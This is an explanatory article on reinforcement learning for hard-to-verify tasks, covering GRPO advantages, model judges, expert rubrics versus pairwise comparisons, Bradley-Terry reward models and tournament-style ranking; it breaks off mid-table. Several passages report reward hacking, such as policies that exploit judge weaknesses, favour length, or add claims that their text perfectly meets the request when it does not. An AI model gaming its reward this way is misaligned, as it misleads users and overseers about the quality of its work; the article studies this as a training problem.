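# Training AI on tasks that are hard to check: comparing answers and grading them against evolving rubrics

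## Why some tasks are hard to check, and how a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The result depends on how the attempts are scored. For a sum or a piece of software, a short program can compare the result with an answer key or run the software to see whether it works. No such program exists for legal advice, a research plan or a short story, so someone who knows the subject has to read and judge the answer.

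A *hard-to-verify task* is one whose answers can't be marked by a program or with an answer key, so judging them takes expertise, time or both. Researchers also call these tasks "fuzzy", "open-ended" or "non-verifiable". The two main ways to score the answers are to compare them with one another and to grade them against written criteria.

### One question, three obstacles

A 70-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. A good reply might fill a page. It would explain that taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, suggest alternatives to discuss with her doctor or pharmacist, describe the signs of internal bleeding, and ask what else she takes, preferably without frightening her.

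No program can mark that page. Two excellent replies may hardly share a sentence, so we learn little by comparing a reply with a reference answer. Older automatic metrics did roughly this by counting shared runs of words. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* notes that they tend to track human preferences poorly. Searching for key phrases is no better, since a reply that denies any risk of bleeding also contains the word "bleeding". A layperson can tell whether the page is clear and polite, but will miss a wrong dose and is even less likely to notice a missing warning.

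This question combines three obstacles that occur separately in other tasks. Many people can judge a short story, but it has no single right answer, so its score has to allow for many kinds of good story. A slide from a rare tumour has a right answer, but few pathologists can give it, so it helps to record an expert's knowledge once in a form that other people or models can apply. Checking every citation in a two-hundred-page report takes days of work but no rare skill, so the obvious remedy is to split the work up or automate it.

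*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies the case where experts can judge answers well but the model produces them far faster than experts can read. It treats answers that no human can judge as a separate, harder problem. For training on knowledge work, *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open-source models, lists batches of 64 prompts with 32 answers to each, or 2,048 answers. A physician who took five minutes per answer would need about 170 hours, more than four working weeks, to grade a single batch. Ye and Benton used about 100,000 scored answers when they trained directly on an expert's scores, which was practical because the "expert" was a stronger language model. At five minutes per answer, a human would need over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time reading.

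### From score to update

The model in training is the *policy*, and one answer sampled from it, along with any tool use that led to it, is a *rollout*. The number that a rollout earns is its *reward*. A round of training goes like this:

1. Take a prompt from the training set.
2. Sample a group of rollouts from the policy. They differ because a language model picks each next token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it has computed.
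3. Give each rollout a reward.
4. Adjust the policy's weights so that the tokens in the better rollouts become somewhat more probable and the tokens in the worse ones somewhat less.
5. Repeat with the updated policy, which now writes slightly different answers.

Nothing in this loop requires the policy to see a correct answer. It only needs step 3 to put better rollouts above worse ones.

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program carries out step 3. The reward is typically 1 if the final answer matches the key or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, describes such a set-up. It used question-and-answer pairs for mathematics and science, puzzles such as Sudoku, and software problems from GitHub with executable tests, and its infrastructure ran more than 10,000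 isolated test environments at once. A fixed rule is cheap to run. It is also hard to exploit, which Wolfe gives as the reason developers can run RLVR for longer and on more data than training against a learned scoring model, whose mistakes the policy eventually exploits.

But the rule needs something to check against, which limits RLVR to mathematics, code, logic puzzles and similar tasks. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call what this leaves out the "verification gap". One can try to make a task checkable by changing the question. For example, "May a patient on warfarin take ibuprofen freely, yes or no?" has an answer key. But training on it would reward the right word and would not directly improve the page of explanation that the woman with the sore knee needs.

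Before RLVR, the usual approach to open-ended tasks was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, and developers train a separate *reward model* to predict those choices by giving each answer a single number. This approach can be used for any subject on which people can express a preference, but it requires many thousands of comparisons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also points out that such reward models tend to rely on superficial features like length and formatting.

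### Only differences within the group count

Most of the work on hard-to-verify tasks uses one particular recipe for step 4, *group relative policy optimization* or GRPO, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, needed a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how good an answer one should expect at each point. GRPO drops that model and takes the group's own average as the expectation. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the *advantage* of rollout $i$ is

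$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Suppose four replies to the warfarin question earn 0.85, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.15. The mean is 0.5. The squared distances from it average 0.0625, whose square root, 0.25, is the standard deviation.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
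|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| D | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

The update raises the probability of every token in reply A, lowers the probability of every token in D, and barely changes those in B and C. GRPO limits how much any one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of itself. When the reward comes only at the end of an answer, all its tokens share one advantage. If reply A contains one bad sentence among twenty good ones, the bad sentence is reinforced with the rest. Only other groups, in which similar sentences lower a reply's score, can correct the mistake.

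Adding 0.1 to all four rewards also raises the mean by 0.1, so the advantages don't change. A judge that is too generous to every reply by the same amount therefore does no harm. But if all four replies earn the same reward, whether 0.5 or 1, every numerator is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, however good or bad the replies are. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as "entirely about the relative value of a completion to its peers", and gives this as the reason GRPO often uses many more samples per prompt than older methods. DeepSeekMath used 64 rollouts per question and Gunjal and colleagues used 16, while the settings in *K2-Horizon* range from 8 for instruction following to 128 for tool use.

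People who build training tasks have to plan around this. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model plays a game in which it earns a reward of 1 for leaving a room in time. With the original limit of 20 steps, every attempt would have won and no group would have provided any signal, so the training runs used limits of 4 to 7. For the same reason, when Moonshot AI chose mathematics and logic problems for Kimi K2, it kept only those of moderate difficulty, judged by how often an earlier version of the model solved them.

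Dividing by the standard deviation makes the push on the policy as strong for closely spaced rewards as for widely spaced ones. If the four rewards were 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465, their spread would be a tenth of what it was, but the advantages would still be 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. If the scoring is noisy, these small differences may be only noise, and the policy still gets a full-strength push. When Ye and Benton had a strong model grade the same story repeatedly, its marks varied with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100, well above the 2.5 points in this example. Some training recipes, including Kimi K2's and the one in the room-escape experiments, subtract the group's mean but skip the division, so a group with closely spaced rewards produces a weak push. With either method, a group whose rewards are all equal produces no push.

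### When a model can do the judging

GRPO can use rewards from any source. DeepSeekMath itself scored its mathematics answers with a learned reward model. For hard-to-verify tasks, the rewards now often come from a *judge*, a language model that receives a prompt and one or more answers and returns a verdict. Wolfe describes the usual arrangements. In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two answers. A *pointwise score* is a mark for one answer on its own. In either case, the judge may also receive a reference answer. A judge can grade a batch of 2,048 replies without physicians, but it has known biases, including a tendency to favor longer answers, its own answers and answers in a certain position.

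Wolfe also notes that judges do badly on prompts they could not have answered themselves, and this weakness matters more here. A judge that has no information about the interaction between warfarin and ibuprofen will give a high mark to a fluent reply that leaves it out, and training will then produce more such replies. So a judge is useful only if judging is easier than answering or the judge has information that the policy lacks.

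Judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A Sudoku takes work to solve but only a minute to check, and seeing that an experiment has no control group is easier than designing the experiment. But the gap varies a lot from task to task. In the warfarin case it is small, because anyone who can spot the missing warning knows most of what it takes to write the reply, so the judge needs outside knowledge.

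Ye and Benton measured how much a model improves when its judge is no stronger than the model being trained. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A much stronger Claude model played the expert. Training directly on the expert's marks raised those marks by 39 points for the stories and 18 for the plans. When each model was instead trained on marks from a weak judge, which was the same model with a grading prompt, it recovered 8% of that gain for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 points and 7. After a few hundred steps, the expert's marks began to fall while the weak judge's kept rising. The percentages overstate how well the weak judge works alone, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the best moment to stop training.

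Giving the judge more to go on helps. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations for which physicians have written grading criteria, and tested it on 1,000 others. With a judge that simply marked each reply from 1 to 10, the trained model scored 23.9%. When the judge could also see a reference answer, the result was 31.7%. Training the policy to imitate expert answers, with no judge at all, gave only 20.4%. Expert answers seem to do more good in the judge's prompt than as text for the policy to copy, which is what one would expect if recognising a good reply is easier than producing one. (A caution: in the paper's main tests one and the same model, GPT-4o mini, did the marking both in training and in evaluation, so part of any gain there may come from learning what that model likes.)

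### Comparisons and rubrics

Each of the two main signals addresses one of these conditions. A pairwise comparison makes judging easier because the judge only has to decide which of two replies is better, such as when only one mentions bleeding, rather than score each out of ten. Ranking methods can turn many such verdicts into rewards. A *rubric* supplies knowledge the judge may lack. It is a list of weighted criteria, usually written for one prompt, each of which an answer meets or fails. One criterion could be "Warns that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding". A judge that would have missed the interaction can still check whether the reply mentions it. Gunjal and colleagues observe that RLVR is a special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches the key.

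Developers' reports show both signals in use, generally alongside RLVR. For creative writing and open questions, Kimi K2 compared its own answers in pairs, with rubrics to guide the comparison. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends model judges to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce documents and other artifacts, using several alternative rubrics to keep the policy from overfitting to one. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes how StepFun trained a dedicated judge to reproduce a stronger model's verdicts, because grading a single long research report on its full rubric would take dozens of calls to a large model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek keeps rule-based checks for easy tasks, but for "hard-to-verify tasks" it replaces conventional reward models with rubric-guided data and a judge that writes out its reasoning. These developers are all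 Chinese, so their reports are a poor guide to practice at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

In DeepSeek-V4, as in Kimi K2, the policy judges its own answers. A similar arrangement did very badly for Ye and Benton, but both companies add training for the judging. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train the model to judge as well as answer, with a small, varied set of human annotations. Moonshot AI kept updating Kimi K2's judging on rollouts from mathematics, code and other tasks where a program had already checked the answers, hoping that better judgement there would carry over to tasks without an answer key.

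## What to ask scarce experts for: comparisons or criteria

Experts have to supply the knowledge that a judge lacks, and their time is expensive. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) valued 242 hours of lawyers' work at about $48,500, or $200 an hour on average. It used hourly rates of $1,000 for lawyers at large firms and $125 for the more numerous lawyers who came through a data company. Experts can spend that time comparing answers, grading them against criteria, or writing the criteria for a model to apply.

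### The case for comparison

The method goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he treats the apparent quality of a thing as varying a little from one look to the next. If two essays are close in quality, the worse one will sometimes seem better, and the closer they are, the more often this happens. So the proportion of judgements that favour one essay measures the distance between the two:

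$$S_1 - S_2 = x_{12}\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the essays' positions on the scale, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are how much each essay's apparent quality varies, and $r$ is the correlation between those variations. Judges don't have to give marks, because $x_{12}$ is the proportion of judgements that favour the first essay, converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. It is 0.44 when 67% of judgements favour the first essay and 1.28 when 90% do, which puts the essays almost three times as far apart.

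Comparisons help because experts use rating scales differently. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had fifteen specialists rate Chinese paintings from 1 to 5. One specialist's average mark was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of marks that were 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81% across specialists. A strict expert and a generous one can still agree on which of two paintings is better.

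Comparison can also draw on knowledge that experts can't put into words. Education researchers have used it to assess essays and qualities such as "conceptual understanding", which are hard to define in a marking scheme. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) also describes a study in which 142 Brazilian legislators chose which of two ministries their party would rather have. Their choices showed how much they valued each ministry, which objective indicators had not fully captured. *LegalBench2* (Guha, 2026) makes a similar case for law, arguing that legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which work is better. The benchmark therefore ranks responses by the pairwise preferences of several attorneys.

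It is less clear how much of this rests on psychology. Thurstone's law converts the proportion of times one item is preferred to another into a distance between them on a scale. It involves no test of comparisons against ratings, although Xi, Capak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Separation*, credit it with establishing that people are more reliable when they compare than when they rate. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, complain that the literature treats the method's psychological basis superficially. Jones and Inglis (2023), in *The validity of comparative judgement*, responded by summarising a decade of findings on validity and reliability from a research programme that Jones led.

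Comparative judgement usually works without the statistics that turn the verdicts into scores. *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* went back to published studies and used raw scores instead, and the results got worse in only about a fifth of cases. This bears on another objection, that the benefit comes from the statistics and ordinary marks would gain from the same treatment, though it doesn't test it directly. Some people also don't really compare. An *Editorial* (2022) in the Cambridge assessment journal *Research Matters* reports that some examiners, even when told not to mark the scripts, could only choose between them by marking both, so each comparison took as much work as two markings.

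### The case for criteria

If a lawyer says only that memo A is better than memo B, the developer doesn't learn whether B misread a clause or was just badly organised. Grading B against a list of criteria shows which ones it failed. Another lawyer can dispute one criterion without having to reassess the whole memo, and the developer can reuse the list to grade the next memo on the same question.

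A comparison also yields little information for the effort it takes. Xi and colleagues found that detecting whether a yes-or-no classifier treats a group unfairly takes twice as many compared pairs as labelled examples for the same statistical power.

An expert writing a rubric has to think of the criteria in advance and may leave out the one that would have decided a comparison. Grading against a list also doesn't fully remove the influence of overall impressions. Yang and colleagues point to research on "halo effects", in which a rater's general opinion of a piece of work affects the mark for each item.

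### Thirty legal tasks, two ways of judging

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on the same tasks with the same pool of experts. The 30 tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey, and included rewriting an indemnification clause in the client's favour and drafting counter-arguments to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts had written a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other legal experts had reviewed it.

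A test like this requires answers whose relative quality is already known, because it would be circular to let either method decide which is better. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels, with a prompt that asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgement and nuance. They generated 50 versions for every task and level so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky sample. They deliberately kept the differences between levels subtle. GPT-5.4, used as a check, preferred the excellent answer to the good one 69% of the time.

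The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either graded all three against the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no ties allowed. The method alternated from task to task.

| | Comparisons | Rubric gradings |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Median time for each | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
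| Win rate (chance = 0.5) | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Rank correlation (chance = 0) | 0.908 | 0.150 |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the answer from the higher level won the comparison or got the higher rubric score, with tied scores counting as half a win. By this measure, the rubrics did only slightly better than chance, and they took more than twice as long as the comparisons.

The scores for individual criteria help explain this. Yang and colleagues compared the points that two answers from different levels earned on a single criterion, and about three quarters of these comparisons were ties. The excellent answer earned more points than the intermediate one 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. Even a sensible criterion can't help rank two answers that earn the same points on it.

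When lawyers did the grading, removing the penalties for errors barely changed the rankings, so penalties were not the main problem. They mattered more when GPT-5.4 did the grading. As answer quality rose, its average positive points increased from 9.4 to 9.9 to 10.3, but its average deductions grew from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers scored lowest.

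### Why 0.908 against 0.150 exaggerates the gap

The two measures use the same judgements, but the difference in rank correlation (0.758) is six times the difference in win rate (0.127), mostly because the rank correlation pools the judgements. The win rate scores each judgement separately. For the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues combined all the judgements on a task into one ranking of the three levels, then compared it with the intended order.

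Pooling cancels random errors. Each pair of levels on each task received between 11 and 23 comparisons. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority will be right only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a 13-point gap between individuals to a 29-point gap between majorities. The real data show a similar gap, with the pooled comparisons putting excellent above intermediate in 29 of the 30 tasks and the pooled rubric scores doing so in 17.

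Having only three levels widens the gap further. Without ties, the rank correlation of three items can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The scale also runs from −1 to 1, with chance at 0, which makes any distance from chance look twice as large as on a scale from 0 to 1.

The pooled figure suits a benchmark on which many lawyers judge the same few systems. In training, a rollout seldom gets more than a handful of judgements, so the win rate is the better guide. Yang and colleagues point out that pooling doesn't help when a rubric leaves out whatever makes the better answer better, because more graders will only agree more firmly on the wrong order.

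### The longer answer usually won

In the original comparisons, the answer from the higher level was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Excellent answers were typically twice as long as intermediate ones. A lawyer who simply picked the longer answer would have beaten every expert in the study, and every model. (All eight models that Yang and colleagues tried as judges also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, had a win rate of 0.890.)

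To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent answer and had the model rewrite the intermediate one at the same quality setting, but longer than the excellent answer by the same margin. If the excellent answer had 1,400 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate answer would have about 1,800. In 300 repeated judgements, the excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so the lawyers now preferred the intermediate answer more often than not.

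A simple model splits the original advantage into a part $L$ that goes with length and a part $Q$ that goes with everything else, and assumes that the reversal flips $L$ and leaves $Q$ alone:

$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $L = 0.133$, which leaves $Q = 0.070$. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' 20.3-point margin over chance. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. For two answers of equal length, the model implies a win rate of 57.0%. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they cover different sets of pairs and the reversal applied only to comparisons.

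Yang and colleagues reply that longer answers may also be better. Good legal work deals with edge cases and competing readings, which takes words, and a model that has to write a longer memo may well include more useful analysis. The experiment can't rule this out. But if the extra words added substance, one might expect the choice to be easier when the answers differed more in length. In the original data, the lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the difference in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. Whichever explanation is right, a policy trained on such comparisons will learn that longer answers are preferred.

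### Better according to whom?

In this study, the prompt defined quality, and it moved all six qualities up or down together. Real memos are more mixed and may be deep but imprecise, or thorough but muddled. Yang and colleagues generated some answers with mixed profiles and found a similar advantage for comparisons (0.58 against 0.45), but only GPT-5.4 judged those answers.

Lawyers with four to seven years of practice had a win rate of 0.743 in comparisons. Those with twenty years or more had 0.557 in comparisons and 0.506 with the rubrics. If comparison worked by tapping knowledge that experts can't articulate, the most senior lawyers should have gained most from it, but they gained least. Perhaps they were less impressed by length, or "excellent" in the prompt didn't mean what a senior lawyer would mean by it. Either way, the finding weakens the argument from tacit knowledge, at least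 for these answers.

The test also covers only one set of rubrics. Yang and colleagues examined five of them closely, with 84 criteria in all. They matched 67 criteria to the six qualities, but mostly to completeness, so nuance and judgement had little influence on the score. A different rubric might have done better. Nobody trained a model on either kind of judgement. Yang and colleagues cite training experiments in which checklists worked better than reward models built from preferences, though for following instructions rather than for legal work.

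The study of Chinese paintings avoids the problem of length. The same fifteen specialists rated and compared the same 150 paintings, and Zhao and colleagues measured how well their rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. This is evidence only of consistency, because there was no independent standard of which painting was better. The ratings were also marks from 1 to 5 on five aspects rather than a checklist. Still, the result supports the view that comparison removes some of the noise in experts' judgements.

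Comparing paintings also took far more of the experts' time than rating them, about 108 hours against about 7. An expert spent roughly as long on a pair as on a single painting, but had 612 pairs to judge and only 50 paintings to rate. Ratings also made better use of each hour. One specialist's comparisons took around 7 hours and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.860 with the whole panel's comparison ranking. Three specialists' ratings took under an hour and a half in total and gave a ranking that correlated at 0.910 with the whole panel's rating-based ranking.

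### What a hundred hours buys

At the median times in *JudgmentBench*, experts can complete about 3,125 comparisons or 1,268 rubric gradings in 100 hours. At $200 an hour, a comparison costs $6.40 and a grading costs $15.80.

Both counts are optimistic because they use median times, and slow judgements pull the average up. Median times would put the whole study at about 170 hours, but the lawyers spent 242. The figure for comparisons also depends on the study's design, since the three comparisons in a task reused the same three answers and the lawyer had already read both answers by the last one. Pairs of unfamiliar answers would take longer to compare. Yang and colleagues add that some of the speed may come from shortcuts, such as judging answers by their length.

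More importantly, a single comparison doesn't place an answer on a scale. After analysing 101 datasets, Kinnear and colleagues recommend collecting ten comparisons for every item, so each item appears in about twenty. At that rate, 3,125 comparisons will rank some 310 answers. In the same 100 hours, experts could grade each of those answers four times. Software that uses earlier results to pick the most informative pairs could reduce the number of comparisons needed, but it also inflates the usual measure of reliability, so the saving is hard to verify. And where people disagree, more comparisons don't help much. Kinnear and colleagues found unusually low reliability in tastings of coffee, ice cream and pizza, even with more than a hundred comparisons per item.

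Neither 1,268 gradings nor 3,125 comparisons would support much training. The gradings wouldn't cover even one batch of 2,048 answers, the size given in *K2-Horizon*. The comparisons are also hard to reuse, because the policy soon stops writing answers like the ones compared. A reward model trained on them could judge new answers, but it usually needs more than 3,125 comparisons.

A rubric can be reused as it stands. If it takes $W$ minutes of expert time to write and $g$ minutes of expert time to apply, then $n$ gradings cost

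$$\frac{W}{n} + g$$

expert minutes each. With lawyers doing the grading, $g$ is 4.73, and a rubric can never be cheaper than a comparison at 1.92. With a model doing the grading, $g$ is zero and only the writing has to be paid for. Suppose a rubric takes two hours to write. It becomes cheaper than human comparisons after 63 gradings. If the policy writes 32 answers to the prompt on each of ten visits, the rubric serves for 320 gradings, at about 22 seconds of expert time each. A hundred hours would then buy 50 rubrics and 16,000 graded answers, though on only 50 different prompts.

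Two hours per rubric may be too low. Thomson Reuters (2026) reports over 15,000 hours of practitioner and engineering work on CoCoBench, a collection of hundreds of legal tasks with model answers that attorneys drafted and reviewed. Even if there were a thousand tasks, that would be 15 hours each, though some of that time went into software. At 15 hours, a rubric would need 469 gradings to break even.

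A project can also ask experts for both criteria and comparisons. *SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) graded machine-written literature surveys against criteria and used pairwise preferences to decide how much weight to give each aspect. It took the preferences from a model and checked the resulting scores against the judgements of 30 experts. Comparisons can also show whether a rubric ranks answers as experts would. Of 100 expert hours, 80 could go on 40 rubrics and 20 on about 625 comparisons, or roughly 15 for each prompt. The answers compared should preferably be of similar length. If all 15 verdicts concern the same two answers and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about nine times in ten. If each is right 57% of the time, the estimate for answers of equal length, the majority will be right only about seven times in ten. That is too unreliable to reject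 any single rubric, but the results from 40 prompts would show whether the rubrics as a group rank answers as experts do.

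## Turning comparisons into a reward

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every rollout, and a verdict such as "answer A is better than answer B" doesn't provide one. Developers can turn verdicts into rewards in two ways. They can collect comparisons in advance and fit a model that scores new answers one at a time. Or they can have a judge compare the rollouts in each group during training, and reward each rollout according to its rank.

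### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard formula in 1952. The *Bradley-Terry model* gives every answer a score $s$ and assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s_i - s_j = \ln \frac{P}{1 - P}$$

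Suppose experts prefer reply A to reply B 75% of the time. The odds are 3 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than B's. At 90% the odds are 9 to 1 and the gap is 2.20, exactly twice as large. Under Thurstone's law, which uses a bell curve instead, the gap at 90% is 1.9 times the gap at 75%.

The scores also predict the results of comparisons nobody has made. If B in turn beats reply C 75% of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher than C's, and A should beat C 90% of the time. But adding 5 to all three scores would not change any prediction. Comparisons can therefore rank A above B without showing whether either reply is good.

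### Fitting a reward model, and why it goes stale

A reward model can score answers that no expert has compared. It is usually a language model with a changed final layer, which puts out a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. The developer shows it pairs of answers with a known winner and adjusts its weights to reduce the loss

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are its scores for the winner and the loser. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of the verdict that the expert gave. If the reward model puts the winner 1.10 above the loser, that probability is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29. If it puts the winner 0.30 below the loser, the probability is 0.43 and the loss is 0.85. The strength of the correction is one minus the probability, so the misjudged pair moves the scores more than twice as hard as the other one (0.57 against 0.25).

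After fitting, the reward model scores each rollout separately, and the scores go straight into the advantage formula. Eight rollouts need eight evaluations, while comparing every pair would need 28. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, gives this saving as a reason to train a scorer on comparisons but use separate scores during reinforcement learning. Scoring separately may lose some accuracy. In *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a paper on generating driving scenes, a model that scored two pictures of vehicles separately predicted 91% of preferences correctly, while a model that took both pictures together predicted 95%.

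A reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the policy, because it learned from comparisons of the policy's earlier answers. Suppose that in early replies to the warfarin question, the better ones usually told the woman to speak to a pharmacist. The reward model learns to score that advice highly, and training makes it more common, until some replies recommend a pharmacist in every paragraph. The experts' comparisons included no replies like that, so the reward model couldn't learn from them that the repetition is a fault, and its scores may keep rising. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case from creative writing, where policies trained with such reward models add long explanations of how perfectly the text meets the request, even when it doesn't. The developer can refit the reward model on comparisons of the policy's current answers, but has to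 pay for new verdicts each time.

### Comparing rollouts with each other

A judge that compares rollouts during training is always comparing the policy's latest answers, so what it can assess isn't limited by a set of old comparisons. The policy can still learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Writing-Zero was an early method of this kind. Jia and colleagues at Alibaba first trained a judge on about 10,000 pairs of texts with a known winner. For each new pair, the judge writes principles that suit the task, criticises both texts and gives each a score from 0 to 10. During policy training, the method picks one rollout at random as a temporary reference and compares the others with it. A rollout that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and any other gets −1. With eight rollouts, this takes only seven comparisons.

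The rewards depend heavily on which rollout becomes the reference. If it is the second-best, only the best rollout earns +1, and the third-best gets the same −1 as the worst. Averaging over many draws reduces this effect. With an error-free judge, the third-best rollout would beat five of the seven possible references, for an average advantage of about +0.43. Although a single update is crude, Jia and colleagues report steadier improvement and less reward hacking (raising the score without improving the writing) than with a reward model that gives one number per answer.

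### When separate scores bunch together

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that having a judge score each rollout separately, rather than comparing rollouts, works at first but becomes unreliable as the policy improves. The rollouts become more alike, and the judge gives them all similar scores, such as 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. Once the noise in those scores is as large as the real differences between rollouts, much of what GRPO reinforces is noise.

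If real quality and judge noise both follow bell curves of equal width, the marks put two randomly chosen rollouts in the right order 75% of the time. If the noise is three times as wide, this falls to 60%. Zhang and colleagues describe one travel query for which the marks varied about as much between repeated readings as between rollouts in a single reading. Because the marks from a single reading already contain the noise, little of the variation between rollouts can reflect real differences in quality.

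Other developers have seen scores bunch in the same way. *QUEST* (2026), on training agents that write research reports, describes a judge that marked each criterion as unmet, partly met or met. The total was close to the maximum in about half of all cases.

Comparison helps only if the judge can detect a difference between two good rollouts that it misses when it marks them separately. This is plausible, because a judge comparing two itineraries can notice that only one leaves time to change trains. But if two rollouts are equally good, the judge's choice between them is random, and the one it picks still gets a higher reward.

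### Fourteen comparisons instead of 28

ArenaRL's judge receives two complete trajectories, including reasoning and calls to tools such as map search, along with a general rubric. It scores both, then scores them again in reverse order, and ArenaRL adds up the scores. Zhang and colleagues tried five ways of choosing which rollouts to compare.

A *round robin* compares every rollout with every other and scores each one by its share of wins. This should give the most reliable ranking, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group's size. A group of $N$ rollouts needs $N(N-1)/2$ comparisons, which is 28 for eight rollouts and 120 for sixteen.

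*Comparison with an anchor* takes only $N-1$ comparisons, or seven for eight rollouts. The policy writes one of the eight by choosing the most probable token at every step, and this rollout serves as the anchor. The judge compares each of the other seven with the anchor and scores both. It never compares those seven with each other, so if two beat the anchor by a similar margin, their order is uncertain.

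*Seeded elimination* begins with those seven comparisons and uses the results to seed a knockout tournament. The top seed meets the eighth, the second meets the seventh, and so on, which keeps the strongest rollouts from knocking each other out in the first round. Four quarter-finals, two semi-finals and a final add another seven comparisons, for a total of 14 with eight rollouts, or 30 with sixteen. A rollout's rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores break ties between rollouts eliminated in the same round.

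Zhang and colleagues also tried a double-elimination tournament with a random draw, which eliminates a rollout after two losses, and a Swiss system, which pairs rollouts with the same record in each round. They used each design to train Qwen3-8B to plan trips, with groups of eight rollouts. They then measured how often two judges preferred the trained model's output to a baseline from stronger commercial models, excluding ties.

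| Design | Comparisons per group | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random draw | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| Round robin | 28 | 32.9% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model won 16.4% of the time. Seeded elimination and a round robin practically tied, differing by about one of the 250 test requests, but seeded elimination used half as many comparisons. Because the judge reads every pair in both orders, this meant 28 judge calls against 56. The two methods differed more on individual types of request. Seeded elimination did better at finding nearby places (69.9% against 66.3%) and worse at planning routes through several stops (16.9% against 23.3%).

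### From ranks to advantages

ArenaRL turns a ranking into evenly spaced rewards. If the best rollout has rank 0 and the worst has rank $N-1$, then

$$r_i = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}_i}{N - 1}$$

For four rollouts, the rewards are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their mean is 1/2, and their squared distances from it are 1/4, 1/36, 1/36 and 1/4. These average 5/36, so the standard deviation is the square root of 5/36, or about 0.373. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by 0.373 gives the advantages.

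| Rank | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
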